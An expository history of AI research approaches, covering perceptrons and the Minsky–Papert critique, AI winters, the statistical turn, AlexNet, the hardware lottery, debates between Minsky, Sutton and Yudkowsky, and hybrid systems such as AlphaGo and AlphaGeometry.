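In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that a single learning layer has severe limits. They extended XOR to parity, which is whether the number of active points in an image is odd or even. A perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of its intermediate units receives signals from every point in the image. This defeats the purpose of the design, which was to classify an image by adding up many small local observations.

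They also considered whether a perceptron could tell if a figure is all in one piece. Suppose each intermediate unit sees only a small patch of the image, and the machine answers "connected" when the weighted total is above zero. Minsky and Papert drew a long figure in two pieces, which a change at either end would join but a change at both ends would not. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The original figure is in two pieces, so its total must not be above zero.
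2. Changing the left end joins the pieces, so that change must add enough to bring the total above zero.
3. Changing only the right end also joins them, so that change must add enough too.
4. No unit sees both ends, so making both changes adds both amounts, and the total is higher still. The machine answers "connected", but the figure is in two pieces again.

Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer program easily solves both problems by going through the points one at a time. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either. Failing at parity was therefore hardly a defect if the aim was to model human perception.

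Minsky and Papert's proofs did not cover networks with several learning layers. For those networks, they offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called testing that judgement an important research problem.

### Why researchers gave up on neural networks

Two of the three main American groups had largely left neural networks by about 1966, so the dates don't fit well with the popular story that Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) ended neural network research. Papert himself complained, in an essay on The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* page, that the standard history gives him a role in a romantic story with echoes of a fairy tale.

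Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had been looking for a way to train networks with more than one adjustable layer. They "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", he told Olazaran. Widrow moved to adaptive antennas and signal filters, where his learning rule worked well. The group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute could not solve the same problem either, and its funding was running out. It hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach it LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and later built a robot called Shakey. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

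Lack of funding made it harder for neural network research to recover. The Navy's research office gave grants of about $40,000 to $50,000, while the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or millions. Rosenblatt never won that kind of support. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières report in *Neurons Spike Back* (2018) that a small circle of symbolic researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI funding from ARPA and the Air Force between 1964 and 1974. These researchers also had access to large computers, which were scarce.

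In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that the proofs came to count as the end of neural networks because symbolic AI was establishing itself and needed legitimacy. This explains well how people came to treat a theorem about one layer as a reason to reject the whole approach. His earlier thesis went further, claiming that technical superiority always results from the outcome of a controversy and never causes it. His own interviews provide evidence against this claim. Three groups that had every reason to solve the same technical problem failed to do so, and Marshall Yovits, who had handled Rosenblatt's Navy funding, thought a larger machine would have been pointless at the time.

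For almost 25 years, according to the pattern-recognition blog 37steps, people who presented work on multilayer perceptrons were asked whether they had read Minsky and Papert.

### Expert systems and the AI winters

Symbolic AI soon had problems too. In 1967 Minsky predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". Governments expected results sooner, and in the 1970s they cut funding. This began the first "AI winter", a period of little funding or interest.

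In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill published a highly critical report on AI in 1973. One of his main objections was that programs that manage toy examples fail on real problems because of a "combinatorial explosion" in the number of paths to search. Olazaran connects the report with a general cut in robotics funding. ARPA also stopped funding Shakey in the 1970s.

Symbolic AI recovered in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that use rules to encode a specialist's knowledge of a field such as medicine or law. Their builders avoided much of the search problem by restricting each program to one field. Companies set up AI groups, investors funded start-ups, and attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986.

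These programs were brittle. They worked on cases their builders had foreseen but could fail badly on others. People handle unexpected cases with everyday knowledge that nobody had thought to write down. Even short sentences can require such knowledge, as in a pair credited to Anthony Oettinger, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana." To parse both correctly, a rule-based program must be told that fruit flies exist and time flies do not.

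Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, attributes the decline of rule-based systems to the number of rules they needed before they could do anything useful. The best-known attempt to write enough rules is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give a machine common sense. By 2017 it had 24.5 million rules covering 1.5 million terms, but it was still nowhere near general intelligence.

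The market for expert systems crashed in the late 1980s partly because they ran on specialised computers that could not compete with cheap desktop machines, according to IEEE Spectrum. During this second AI winter, conference attendance fell until about 1999. Some of the decline was a change of label, since companies kept automating decisions with rules in the 1990s but called this "business logic", according to Communications of the ACM.

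### The return of neural networks

Neural networks had come back before the expert-system market collapsed. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* showing that backpropagation could train hidden units, which Widrow had failed to do. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates the first invention of backpropagation to 1963, so a solution may already have existed while Widrow was looking for one.

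Many researchers, including several Nobel laureates, took up neural networks, but others had seen similar enthusiasm before. Tomaso Poggio, a vision researcher at MIT, joked that a virus infects brain scientists every 20 years and makes them uncritically enthusiastic about a new idea. He listed perceptrons as the outbreak of the 1960s and connectionism as that of the 1980s, and he thought neural networks might well fall out of favor as perceptrons had.

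Bell Labs trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, first for US postcodes and then for bank cheques, and a commercial cheque-reading machine used the technology from 1996. But networks with many layers, which should have given the best results, were very hard to train. Many researchers concluded that training them from random starting weights was too difficult.

### The statistical turn

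The method that displaced rules in speech and language came from outside AI. IBM took up speech recognition in the 1970s to find new uses for its mainframe computers. Fred Jelinek's group there used a hidden Markov model, which combines evidence from the sounds with the probability of one word following another. Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist; his group estimated those probabilities from text instead of asking linguists for rules.

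Finding enough text was difficult before the web. IBM's best source was 100 million words of legal documents transcribed for its defense in an antitrust case. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. The group then applied similar methods to translation, with equally impressive results. As computing and storage became cheaper, other researchers could do the same, and by about 1992 statistical parsing had replaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research. In this case, researchers changed approach because statistical methods produced better results, which depended on data and computing power.

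Within AI itself, the turn to probability came with Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, recalled that leading researchers in both the logical and neural-network camps had adopted probability "within just a few years" of Pearl's work. Russell and Peter Norvig's standard 1995 textbook gave probabilistic methods special attention and covered neural networks in one of its 27 chapters.

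The other strong competitor was the support vector machine, a kernel method, which compares examples using a similarity measure called a kernel. To separate two classes, it finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. This calculation has a single best answer, whereas a neural network can end up with different weights depending on where its training started. That probably helped support vector machines when datasets were small and computers slow.

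Hao counted words in the abstracts of all 16,625 papers posted to the AI section of arXiv, an online research archive, from 1993 to November 2018. Words such as "logic", "rule" and "constraint" declined the most, while "data", "network" and "performance" grew the most. Five families of methods, including neural networks, Bayesian networks and support vector machines, competed steadily through the 1990s and 2000s, and neural networks took a clear lead only after 2012.

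A count by Cardon and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They compared the citation records of about 106,000 publications on neural networks and 66,000 on symbolic methods, and found neural networks clearly ahead from the mid-1990s. But they left out Bayesian networks and support vector machines, and they searched a database covering all the sciences, so a paper by an engineer who used a neural network as a tool counted as much as one by an AI researcher. Together, the two counts suggest that neural networks overtook symbolic methods more than fifteen years before they overtook rival statistical methods.

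Hao also suggested that a different technique had dominated each decade, with Bayesian networks in the 1990s and support vector machines in the 2000s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told her that the 2020s should be no different. This pattern is too neat, because her own data show techniques competing in the 1990s and 2000s rather than one dominating each decade, and they don't cover the years before 1993. Neural networks have also kept their lead well into the 2020s.

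### AlexNet

Neural networks had their first big win over an established rival in speech recognition. In 2009 Hinton and two students spent a few months at Microsoft and matched a transcription system the company had been developing for more than a decade. Researchers in other fields switched to neural networks after a result three years later in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The contest's main measure was the top-5 error rate, the share of photographs for which the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses.

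Hinton entered the contest with his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives the winning error rate as 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) shows that the 15.3% came from entries trained on extra images. With only the contest's own training images, their network, AlexNet, had an error rate of 16.4%, still almost 10 points lower than the runner-up's. The figure for 2010 comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

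| Contest entry | Top-5 error |
| --- | --- |
| 2010 winner | 28.2% |
| 2011 best entry | 25.8% |
| 2012 runner-up | 26.2% |
| 2012 AlexNet, contest images only | 16.4% |
| 2012 AlexNet, extra training images | 15.3% |

The runner-up in 2012 did slightly worse than the best entry of 2011, so the older methods may have been stalling.

AlexNet relied mostly on older methods. It was a convolutional network, which scans an image with the same small feature detectors at every position, and researchers had trained such networks with backpropagation since 1989. Krizhevsky and his colleagues improved the design with units whose output does not level off at high values, which made training several times faster. They also used dropout, a recent technique that switches off half the units in some layers at random during training to keep the network from memorising its examples. Rescaling the units' outputs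 cut the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points.

The sizes of the network and its training set had changed much more. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, while most earlier collections of labelled images had contained only tens of thousands. Training took five to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games. In a preface to a 2017 reprint, the three researchers wrote that deep networks had disappointed people in the 1980s because the networks needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

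A vision researcher recalled to Cardon and colleagues that, at the announcement, Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of ImageNet, asked Yann LeCun whether these models were really so different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s. LeCun replied that they were "exactly the same". This was a slight exaggeration, since the newer models had new units and dropout. Almost everyone in the next year's contest used neural networks.

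### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example of a good idea that lost for decades is neural networks. Training them mostly means multiplying big tables of numbers. An ordinary processor handles instructions one at a time and spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, whereas a GPU does many simple multiplications at once. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

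Software may have mattered too. LISP and Prolog, the languages that AI students had to learn, handled logical rules well but were awkward for neural networks. Hooker argues that this helped keep symbolic AI popular.

Her account explains the long delay for neural networks better than it explains the fall of symbolic AI. She says that most of the special-purpose AI computers of the 1980s favoured logic programming, so symbolic AI lost its lead despite having suitable hardware. Better chips would also not have removed the need to write Cyc's rules by hand.

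Neural networks lacked more than hardware. Researchers were already running them on GPUs in 2004, but the ImageNet collection did not appear until 2009 and its contest began in 2010. Hooker acknowledges that an idea needs many conditions to be right at once and can fail for lack of any one, and compares successful ideas to the happy families in *Anna Karenina*. She also concedes that it is hard to know whether a given idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

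A method's success affects which chips companies build next, so the lottery is not entirely random. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) cites Kuhn's observation that the reigning paradigm shapes the development of new tools. Designing a new chip took two to three years and cost $30 million to $80 million when Hooker wrote, so manufacturers prefer to build for methods that already have customers. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips designed for mainstream neural networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls the effect double-edged because it speeds up work on methods that suit the chips but can hold back ideas that might be better in the long run.

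### Were these revolutions?

Parts of this history closely resemble Kuhn's account. Minsky saw parity as a fatal anomaly while Block saw it as a harmless puzzle, because they disagreed about what a perceptron was for. Neural networks disappeared from AI textbooks after symbolic AI won, which fits Kuhn's view that textbooks written after a revolution hide what came before it. Shortly before AlexNet, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Within a few years, the field's standards had changed, and accuracy counted for more than that kind of insight.

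A Kuhnian revolution overthrows a field's paradigm, but AI as a whole seldom had one. Neural-network researchers formed a separate school rather than breaking away from symbolic AI. Many worked in engineering or psychology departments, and from 1987 they had their own conference, which by the 2010s was much larger than the main American AI conference. In 2011, the chair of the main European AI conference tried to recruit machine-learning specialists to its programme committee, but few were interested. For most of the period, a change in the leading approach meant that one school had gained money and followers at a rival's expense.

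The statistical turn in language research has the best claim to be a revolution, because a single field gave up both its dominant method, hand-written rules, and the belief that a program must understand language to process it. The events of 2012 look more like a young field getting its first paradigm, as results on a shared problem, the ImageNet contest, won over the rival schools. Vision researchers who disliked neural networks had already accepted the contest's scoring, so they could not easily dismiss a neural network's win.

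Methods that lost the lead usually survived as parts of other systems. When Apple put Siri on its phones in 2011, the assistant's speech recognition used the same basic statistical approach that IBM had developed. Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff devised a learning rule for neural networks in 1959. Widrow told Olazaran that by the late 1980s even the cheapest modems contained a chip that used this rule to adapt to the telephone line, which made the chip in effect a neural network with one neuron.

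## Should researchers back one method or use whatever works?

The AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Richard Sutton drew nearly opposite conclusions from decades of watching methods rise and fall. Minsky thought no single method would ever be enough. Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning, thinks general methods that can use ever more computing power work best in the end. If Minsky is right, machines should improve gradually as researchers add and connect parts. Sutton's view implies long periods in which progress follows computing power, with an occasional upheaval when researchers in a field abandon their hand-built methods.

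### Minsky's case for many methods

Minsky (1990) wrote in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* that asking which approach is best is "simply a wrong question". Neural networks were popular again, and he blamed both camps for the rivalry. In his view, symbolic researchers cared so much about consistency and proof that their programs could not cope with exceptions. Connectionists wanted networks with as little built-in structure as possible, so that one design could learn anything. Minsky objected that even a seemingly neutral network contains an assumption about which things are similar.

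Much of the essay explains where each kind of representation fails. Logic demands exact matches, and it can hide obvious likenesses. Suppose a program has to compare three claims about four statements: that at least one of them is true, that at least two are, and that at least three are. In a standard logical form, the claims look like this:

- A or B or C or D
- AB or AC or AD or BC or BD or CD
- ABC or ABD or ACD or BCD

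They differ only in a number, which is obvious to someone who writes them as counts, but a program that compares them term by term finds almost nothing in common.

As a rule-based system grows, each new rule is more likely than the last to interact with the others in unexpected ways. If no rule fits a case exactly, the program has to pick the closest, but the rules provide no measure of closeness.

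Networks are good at judging closeness, but Minsky expected them to struggle with nested sentences and with objects in cluttered scenes. He also thought they would be bad at search, which requires a program to try one option, remember the result and go back to where it started. He attributed much of this to a lack of short-term memory. He considered the most serious problem to be what he called opacity, meaning that nothing outside a network can access the knowledge in its weights.

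Minsky concluded that a machine needs several representations at once to solve very hard problems. A person who hears "Mary gave Jack the book" may picture the scene, recall how giving usually goes and guess at Mary's motives. If one of these approaches fails, the person can try another, but a machine with only one representation has no alternative. A machine with several would also need managers, which are parts that choose the method suited to each problem. When two pieces of knowledge conflict, for instance, Minsky suggested ignoring both and consulting a third.

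Minsky thought both camps had wrongly copied physics and should learn from biology instead. Physicists explain a great deal with a few principles, but a brain is a collection of specialised systems that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. He expected the design of minds to become something like sculpture, with people connecting ready-made learning modules to huge stores of pre-programmed common sense. He also considered an alternative, one enormous network that would learn everything by itself. He wrote that evolution had shown this was possible in principle, but that it had taken a billion years.

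### Neats and scruffies

The terms "neat" and "scruffy", the last pair in Minsky's title, came from Roger Schank, who worked on getting computers to understand language. In the mid-1970s Schank called researchers who built on logic neats and called himself a scruffy, because he stored everyday knowledge in large, untidy networks of concepts. Neats hope to extend one formal method until it produces intelligence, and they like to prove that their programs work. Scruffies combine any methods and hand-written code that produce the right behaviour, and they test their programs as they go.

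Scruffy programs were often hard to extend. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, obeyed typed English commands in a simulated world of toy blocks, but it was too tangled to expand into a general language system. Neat programs struggled with everyday life, which is full of exceptions to tidy rules. In 1983 Nils Nilsson, then president of the main American AI association, told its members that the field needed both approaches.

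The dispute between neats and scruffies is separate from the one between symbols and networks. A logical theorem prover and Cyc, Lenat's enormous collection of common-sense rules, are both symbolic, but the theorem prover is neat and Cyc is scruffy. Modern neural networks are neat in that a single mathematical procedure adjusts all the weights, but scruffy in that engineers find good layer sizes, training settings and mixtures of data largely by trial and error. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig described the trend towards formal methods as a victory for the neats in the 2003 edition of their textbook, but they had changed their minds by the 2021 edition.

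### Two meanings of "whatever works"

Minsky's advice was about designing a single system. A spam filter built on his plan might use rules to check the address book, a Bayesian network to account for competitions the recipient has entered, and a neural network to assess the wording. A fourth part would select which of them to rely on.

People also use "whatever works" as advice to a whole field, meaning that researchers should move to whichever method gets the best results. This can leave nearly everyone using one method at a time, as happened in computer vision after AlexNet. Progress is then likely to be uneven, because many people change direction at once.

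Choosing methods by their results is risky because a method's current performance is a poor guide to its potential. In the late 1960s, this approach would have meant leaving neural networks, and most researchers did leave. If Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had done the same in the 1990s, when support vector machines often did as well or better, there might have been no AlexNet for others to copy. A field that rewards results therefore still needs a few researchers who ignore current results. It can usually afford to fund them, since a small group testing an unfashionable idea costs little compared with a large project.

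### Is "logical or connectionist" a false choice?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, denied that symbols and networks are the main options. When he told people he worked on AI, they often asked whether he built neural networks or expert systems, and he answered in a blog post of 17 November 2008, "Logical or Connectionist AI?" The short summary that MinibearRex (2012) reposted calls the two "just two different designs out of many possible ones".

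Yudkowsky pointed out that the failures of one method are not evidence that another will work. He was criticizing a common argument in which someone lists the failures of logic-based AI, presents neural networks as its opposite and concludes that neural networks will succeed. He compared this to building a computer without a fan because the last one stopped when someone removed its power cord.

Several existing systems fit neither side. Bayesian networks are parallel and distributed, as people liked to say of neural networks, yet their answers follow from the axioms of probability. Yudkowsky had also seen a video of a walking robot that learned to run in about a minute. It used roughly 20 artificial neurons, each with its own name and equation, and its builders knew exactly how they worked. Methods can even overlap completely, since a single logistic neuron can do the same calculation as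 a Bayesian spam filter.

Minsky concluded that researchers should combine symbols and networks, but Yudkowsky made fun of people who think as hard as they can and come up with a hybrid of the two. If many designs are possible, there is no special reason to think a compromise between two famous ones is the best.

Critics later cited the post when questioning his own judgement, pointing out that he also mocked people's hopes for neural networks. He wrote that networks had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years, and in a comment he called himself "no fan of neurons". Four years later AlexNet, a neural network, won the ImageNet contest.

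His defenders reply that he was criticising how people marketed neural networks, and the idea that a program will think because it looks a bit like a brain. He wrote explicitly that the 30 years of failure did not justify any particular conclusion. They add that the networks of 2008 were unimpressive and that almost everyone misjudged how soon they would improve. In their view, his main objection was that nobody understood what happens inside a network well enough to make a powerful one safe.

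Yudkowsky was never simply a supporter of symbolic AI, but he did expect too little of neural networks. In the same post he wrote that traditional logic-based systems would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. One critic remembered him favouring symbolic methods around 2015, but admitted in January 2026 to having misremembered important details. In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 had gone beyond where he thought stacking more transformer layers would lead, and he agreed that his intuition had been wrong. His point about logic still holds, because the real evidence for neural networks was that they kept getting better as people made them larger, not that expert systems had failed.

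### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that seventy years of AI research show that general methods which make use of computation are the most effective "by a large margin". He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Computing power changes little over the few years of a typical project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what experts know. Over a longer period, far more computation becomes available, and programs that can use it overtake the others. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers enjoy building in their own understanding and dislike seeing that approach outperformed.

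He gives four main examples:

| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Human understanding of the game | Massive search, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge, to reduce the need for search | Search combined with learning from self-play, about 20 years later |
| Speech | Knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract | Hidden Markov models, and later deep learning |
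| Vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed image features | Deep networks |

Sutton thinks search and learning are the two kinds of method that can use more computation without limit. He wants researchers to build methods that let machines make discoveries themselves, because the world is too complicated for anyone to write down.

Sutton's argument needs more than cheaper computation. Suppose the price halves every two years, and expert knowledge makes a program as good as a rival with ten times the computation. The rival will match today's expert program in less than seven years. But if the expert program can also use the cheaper computation, it will have improved too, and the rival will still be behind. Sutton therefore also needs to claim that built-in knowledge stops helping as computation grows, or even gets in the way. He does, arguing that hand-built knowledge tends to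 complicate a program so that it can make less use of general methods, and that time spent on one approach is time taken from the other.

Games provide good evidence for Sutton's view, though the record is less tidy than his summary. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, combined its search with a hand-designed function that scored positions on about 8,000 features, so human knowledge of chess was part of the winning method. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, began by learning from human games, but those examples turned out to be holding it back. The strongest support for Sutton came in 2017, when a successor that learned only from self-play won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

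Studies of research itself also offer support. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites an analysis of 20 years of papers from the leading computer vision conference, which found "strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. That mainly shows what vision researchers chose to work on. The article also cites a better test, which compared techniques for reinforcement learning. General techniques for keeping a network's training stable did much better across many tasks than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning.

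### How much human design is left?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who spent much of his career at MIT, replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He accepted that Sutton had many good examples but disagreed about what they show. According to TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* (2022), Brooks argued that the supposedly brute-force solutions were themselves products of human ingenuity. One of his examples was the convolutional network.

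Convolution greatly reduces how much a network has to learn. Connecting every pixel of a million-pixel image to every unit of an equally large layer takes a trillion weights. A convolutional network can instead apply one three-by-three detector, with nine weights, across the whole image. This works because a cat looks the same wherever it appears in a photograph, and a person had to know that to design the network. People also chose and labelled the photographs. Brooks wanted a full accounting of any solution, including its carbon footprint and all the human ingenuity it requires elsewhere.

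Ashok Goel, a former editor of AI Magazine, has noticed that a connectionist may see a network as having no prior knowledge, while a symbolic researcher sees knowledge in the same network's structure and choice of inputs. Goel also complains that each side attacks a caricature of the other. He argues that symbolic researchers are committed to using knowledge, and that symbols are only one way to store it.

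Sutton and Brooks are closer than they seem, because Sutton mentions convolution as one of the few ideas that modern vision systems keep. They disagree over whether such a general idea counts as built-in knowledge. In 2020 Google researchers applied a transformer to images without convolution. It did worse than convolutional networks when they trained it on the ImageNet photographs alone, but better when they trained it first on about 300 million images. Building in convolution therefore helped when data was scarce and became a slight handicap when data was plentiful, as Sutton would predict. Brooks's point about cost also holds, since someone had to collect the 300 million images and pay for the computers.

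### One master algorithm, or no free lunch?

If general methods keep succeeding, a single one might be able to learn everything. Pedro Domingos, the computer scientist who told Hao that a different technique would dominate each decade, explored this idea in his 2015 book *The Master Algorithm*. He divided machine learning into five schools: symbolic, neural, Bayesian, evolutionary and analogy-based, the last of which includes support vector machines. He hypothesized that one algorithm could learn all knowledge from data, and he thought researchers would find it by unifying the five schools. His own candidate for part of the answer is a hybrid that attaches a numerical weight to each logical rule, so that breaking the rule makes a conclusion less likely instead of impossible.

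Critics of such projects often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for machine learning in 1996. A simple spam filter illustrates the idea. If the filter checks only for the words "prize" and "invoice", there are four kinds of message: those with neither word, only "prize", only "invoice", or both. Suppose the filter has been trained on labelled examples of three kinds and must classify the fourth. Whatever the first three labels were, the fourth kind could be spam or ordinary mail. If both are equally likely, every filter has a 50% chance of being right, including one that guesses at random.

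No learning method beats any other on the kinds of message it has not seen when results are averaged over every possible way of labelling the messages, with each way counted equally. A method can do better only if it relies on an assumption about the world, such as that messages sharing most of their words usually have the same label. Minsky meant something close to this when he denied that any network is neutral.

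The theorem does not show that AI needs many methods, because it counts all possible labellings equally and almost all of them are random. A filter that looks for 20 words can meet about a million kinds of message, and nearly every possible way of labelling them as spam or ordinary mail has no pattern to learn. Real mail has patterns, and so do language, images and physics. One method could therefore be the best for every problem people care about while doing badly on the random ones. Domingos gave much the same answer when he wrote that a learner only has to work in the world we live in. The theorem does not support Minsky's plan either, because a machine that switches between many methods is itself a learning method and does no better than the others on average over all labellings.

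### How Minsky's claims turned out

Minsky made several statements about networks that later systems have put to the test:

| Minsky in 1990 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Networks cannot generally parse nested sentences | Language models handle most of them without a separate parser |
| A trained network needs a new set of weights to do something else | People give one language model thousands of different tasks just by wording their requests differently |
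| Uniform networks may stop working well past a certain size | Transformers, which are stacks of nearly identical layers, improved as developers enlarged them by a factor of thousands |
| Machines will use huge pre-programmed stores of common sense | Language models learned most of theirs from text |
| Networks need short-term memory for reasoning in several steps | Largely right: models do much better when they can write down their working and refer back to it |
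| Nobody outside a network can get at the knowledge in its weights | Still mostly true, although researchers can now interpret some of it |

He was careful about size, writing that for all anyone knew, networks might fail only beyond any scale people would need. His larger mistake was to compare training one huge network with evolution. Evolution had to start from nothing, but developers could start from text in which people had already written down much of what they had learned.

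In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, someone using Minsky's name made the bolder claim that even a network with many layers could not tell whether an image shows one object or several, unless it had about as many layers as the image has points. The commenter admitted to having no proof, and the claim is false. A network can first compute which points touch, then which are joined by a path of up to two steps, then four, then eight, using two layers for each doubling. An image of 1,000 points needs ten doublings, so a little over 20 layers are enough, although this simple design uses hundreds of millions of units for each doubling.

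Like Minsky, Goel underestimated neural networks, writing in the early 2020s that all their known successes were in narrow recognition and classification tasks. That description stopped being reasonable within a few years.

Minsky's advice on how to build a single system has held up better than his forecasts, since many strong systems now combine a network with search, program code or a proof checker. But the parts are far less equal than he imagined. In many of these systems, one large network performs most of the task and also controls when the other tools are used, a job he gave to separate managers. This favours putting most research effort into general methods that improve with computation, and adding other parts for tasks the network does badly.

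### Do language models follow the Bitter Lesson?

Many commentators think language models strongly confirm Sutton's bitter lesson. One article called Grok 3, xAI's language model, another win for the lesson, which prompted *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI* (2025). Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* makes the broader case that progress in AI has come from general-purpose learning on an ever larger scale, not from hand-coded intelligence.

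Sutton disagrees. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models are a dead end. According to Patel's description of the episode, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton's main reason is that the models cannot learn on the job however large they become. Patel revisited the argument a week later in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). As he understands it, Sutton also thinks the models use computation inefficiently and depend on human data, which cannot grow as fast as computing power. Patel accepts some of this, but sees imitation learning as continuous with reinforcement learning and a useful preparation for it.

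Both sides can find support in Sutton's 2019 essay, because he asked for two things that had gone together in his examples. The first was methods that keep improving with more computation, as language models have. The second was machines that make their own discoveries instead of containing ours, but a model trained on human writing starts out with an enormous number of our discoveries.

The history of Go suggests that this dependence could be temporary. AlphaGo learned from human games, but its successor did not need them. Reasoning models have taken a step in the same direction, since reinforcement learning rewards them for correct answers rather than for imitating human text. By late 2026, however, no system trained without human data had overtaken language models at general tasks. Go was an unusually easy case, because the rules determine who has won and a program can play itself millions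 of times. Mathematics and programming offer similar automatic checks. Nobody has an equally easy and reliable way to test whether a legal argument is persuasive or a business plan is sensible, so developers in those areas still rely heavily on human examples and judgement.

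## Which of the three approaches do today's systems use?

Almost every leading AI system is built around a neural network, but many also run search, program code or explicit rules. What each part contributes is easiest to see in games and mathematics, because developers have published many designs and tested some with parts removed.

### AlphaGo

Go has about 10^170 possible positions, far too many to search. AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to select the small part of the game tree worth searching. Its policy network estimated how likely a strong player was to choose each legal move, and its value network estimated who would win from a given position.

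A hand-written search program controlled the process. It applied the rules of Go, kept a tree of possible continuations and repeatedly followed the moves with the highest scores:

score = average result so far + c × P × √(visits to the position) ÷ (1 + visits to the move)

P is the policy network's probability for the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1 and the program has visited a position 100 times. Move A has 80 visits, an average result of 0.55 and a P of 0.5, so it scores 0.61. Move B has 4 visits, an average of 0.50 and a P of 0.3, so it scores 1.10. The program tries B next because it has hardly tested it, even though A has done better so far. As a move gets more visits, its score comes to depend more on its results than on the network's initial probability.

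This is the heuristic search that Newell and Simon described, except that the heuristics come from training. DeepMind measured the value of the search in AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor that learned only from self-play. The full program was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, which predicts how often one player will beat another. The network without search was rated 3,055, a gap that implies it would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Still, the network alone was nearly as strong as the complete 2015 version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui.

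AlphaGo also used probability. It judged positions partly by playing out many games with some randomness and averaging the results. Before the match with Lee, DeepMind tuned the program's settings by Bayesian optimization, which uses a probability model of past trials to choose the next setting to try. The tuning raised AlphaGo's win rate in games against itself from 50% to 66.5%.

### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

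The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six very hard problems for school students. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that two of its hybrid systems had solved four of the 2024 problems, enough for a silver medal.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that suggests new points and lines, and a symbolic engine that applies fixed rules of deduction until nothing new follows. The engine is a forward-chaining program, like the simple rule-based spam filter.

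Suppose lines a and b cross at X, and the task is to prove that X lies on a certain circle. This may be hard for the engine to prove directly. The language model can suggest a new point, X′, where line a meets the circle. The engine then proves that X′ is also on line b. Since the two lines cross only once, X and X′ are the same point, so X is on the circle.

Tests of the original AlphaGeometry on 30 olympiad problems show how much each part contributed:

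| Method | Problems solved out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Symbolic engine with hand-written hints for adding points | 18 |
| Wu's method with older symbolic techniques | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | 27 |

Wu's method turns a geometry problem into algebra without a neural network. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) found that it needed very little computing power. More than half of AlphaGeometry's successes therefore needed no network. *Newclid* (2024), a project to build an easier-to-use replacement for AlphaGeometry, concentrated on the symbolic engine because it contributed more to the results than the language model. But the language model found constructions that hand-written hints had missed.

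The second version improved both parts. Its language model was trained on at least ten times as much data, and its engine took about 3 seconds on a test that had taken the old one 20 minutes. The system solved 84% of the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54%. It could not attempt another 12%, including problems with inequalities or solid shapes, because its formal language could not express them.

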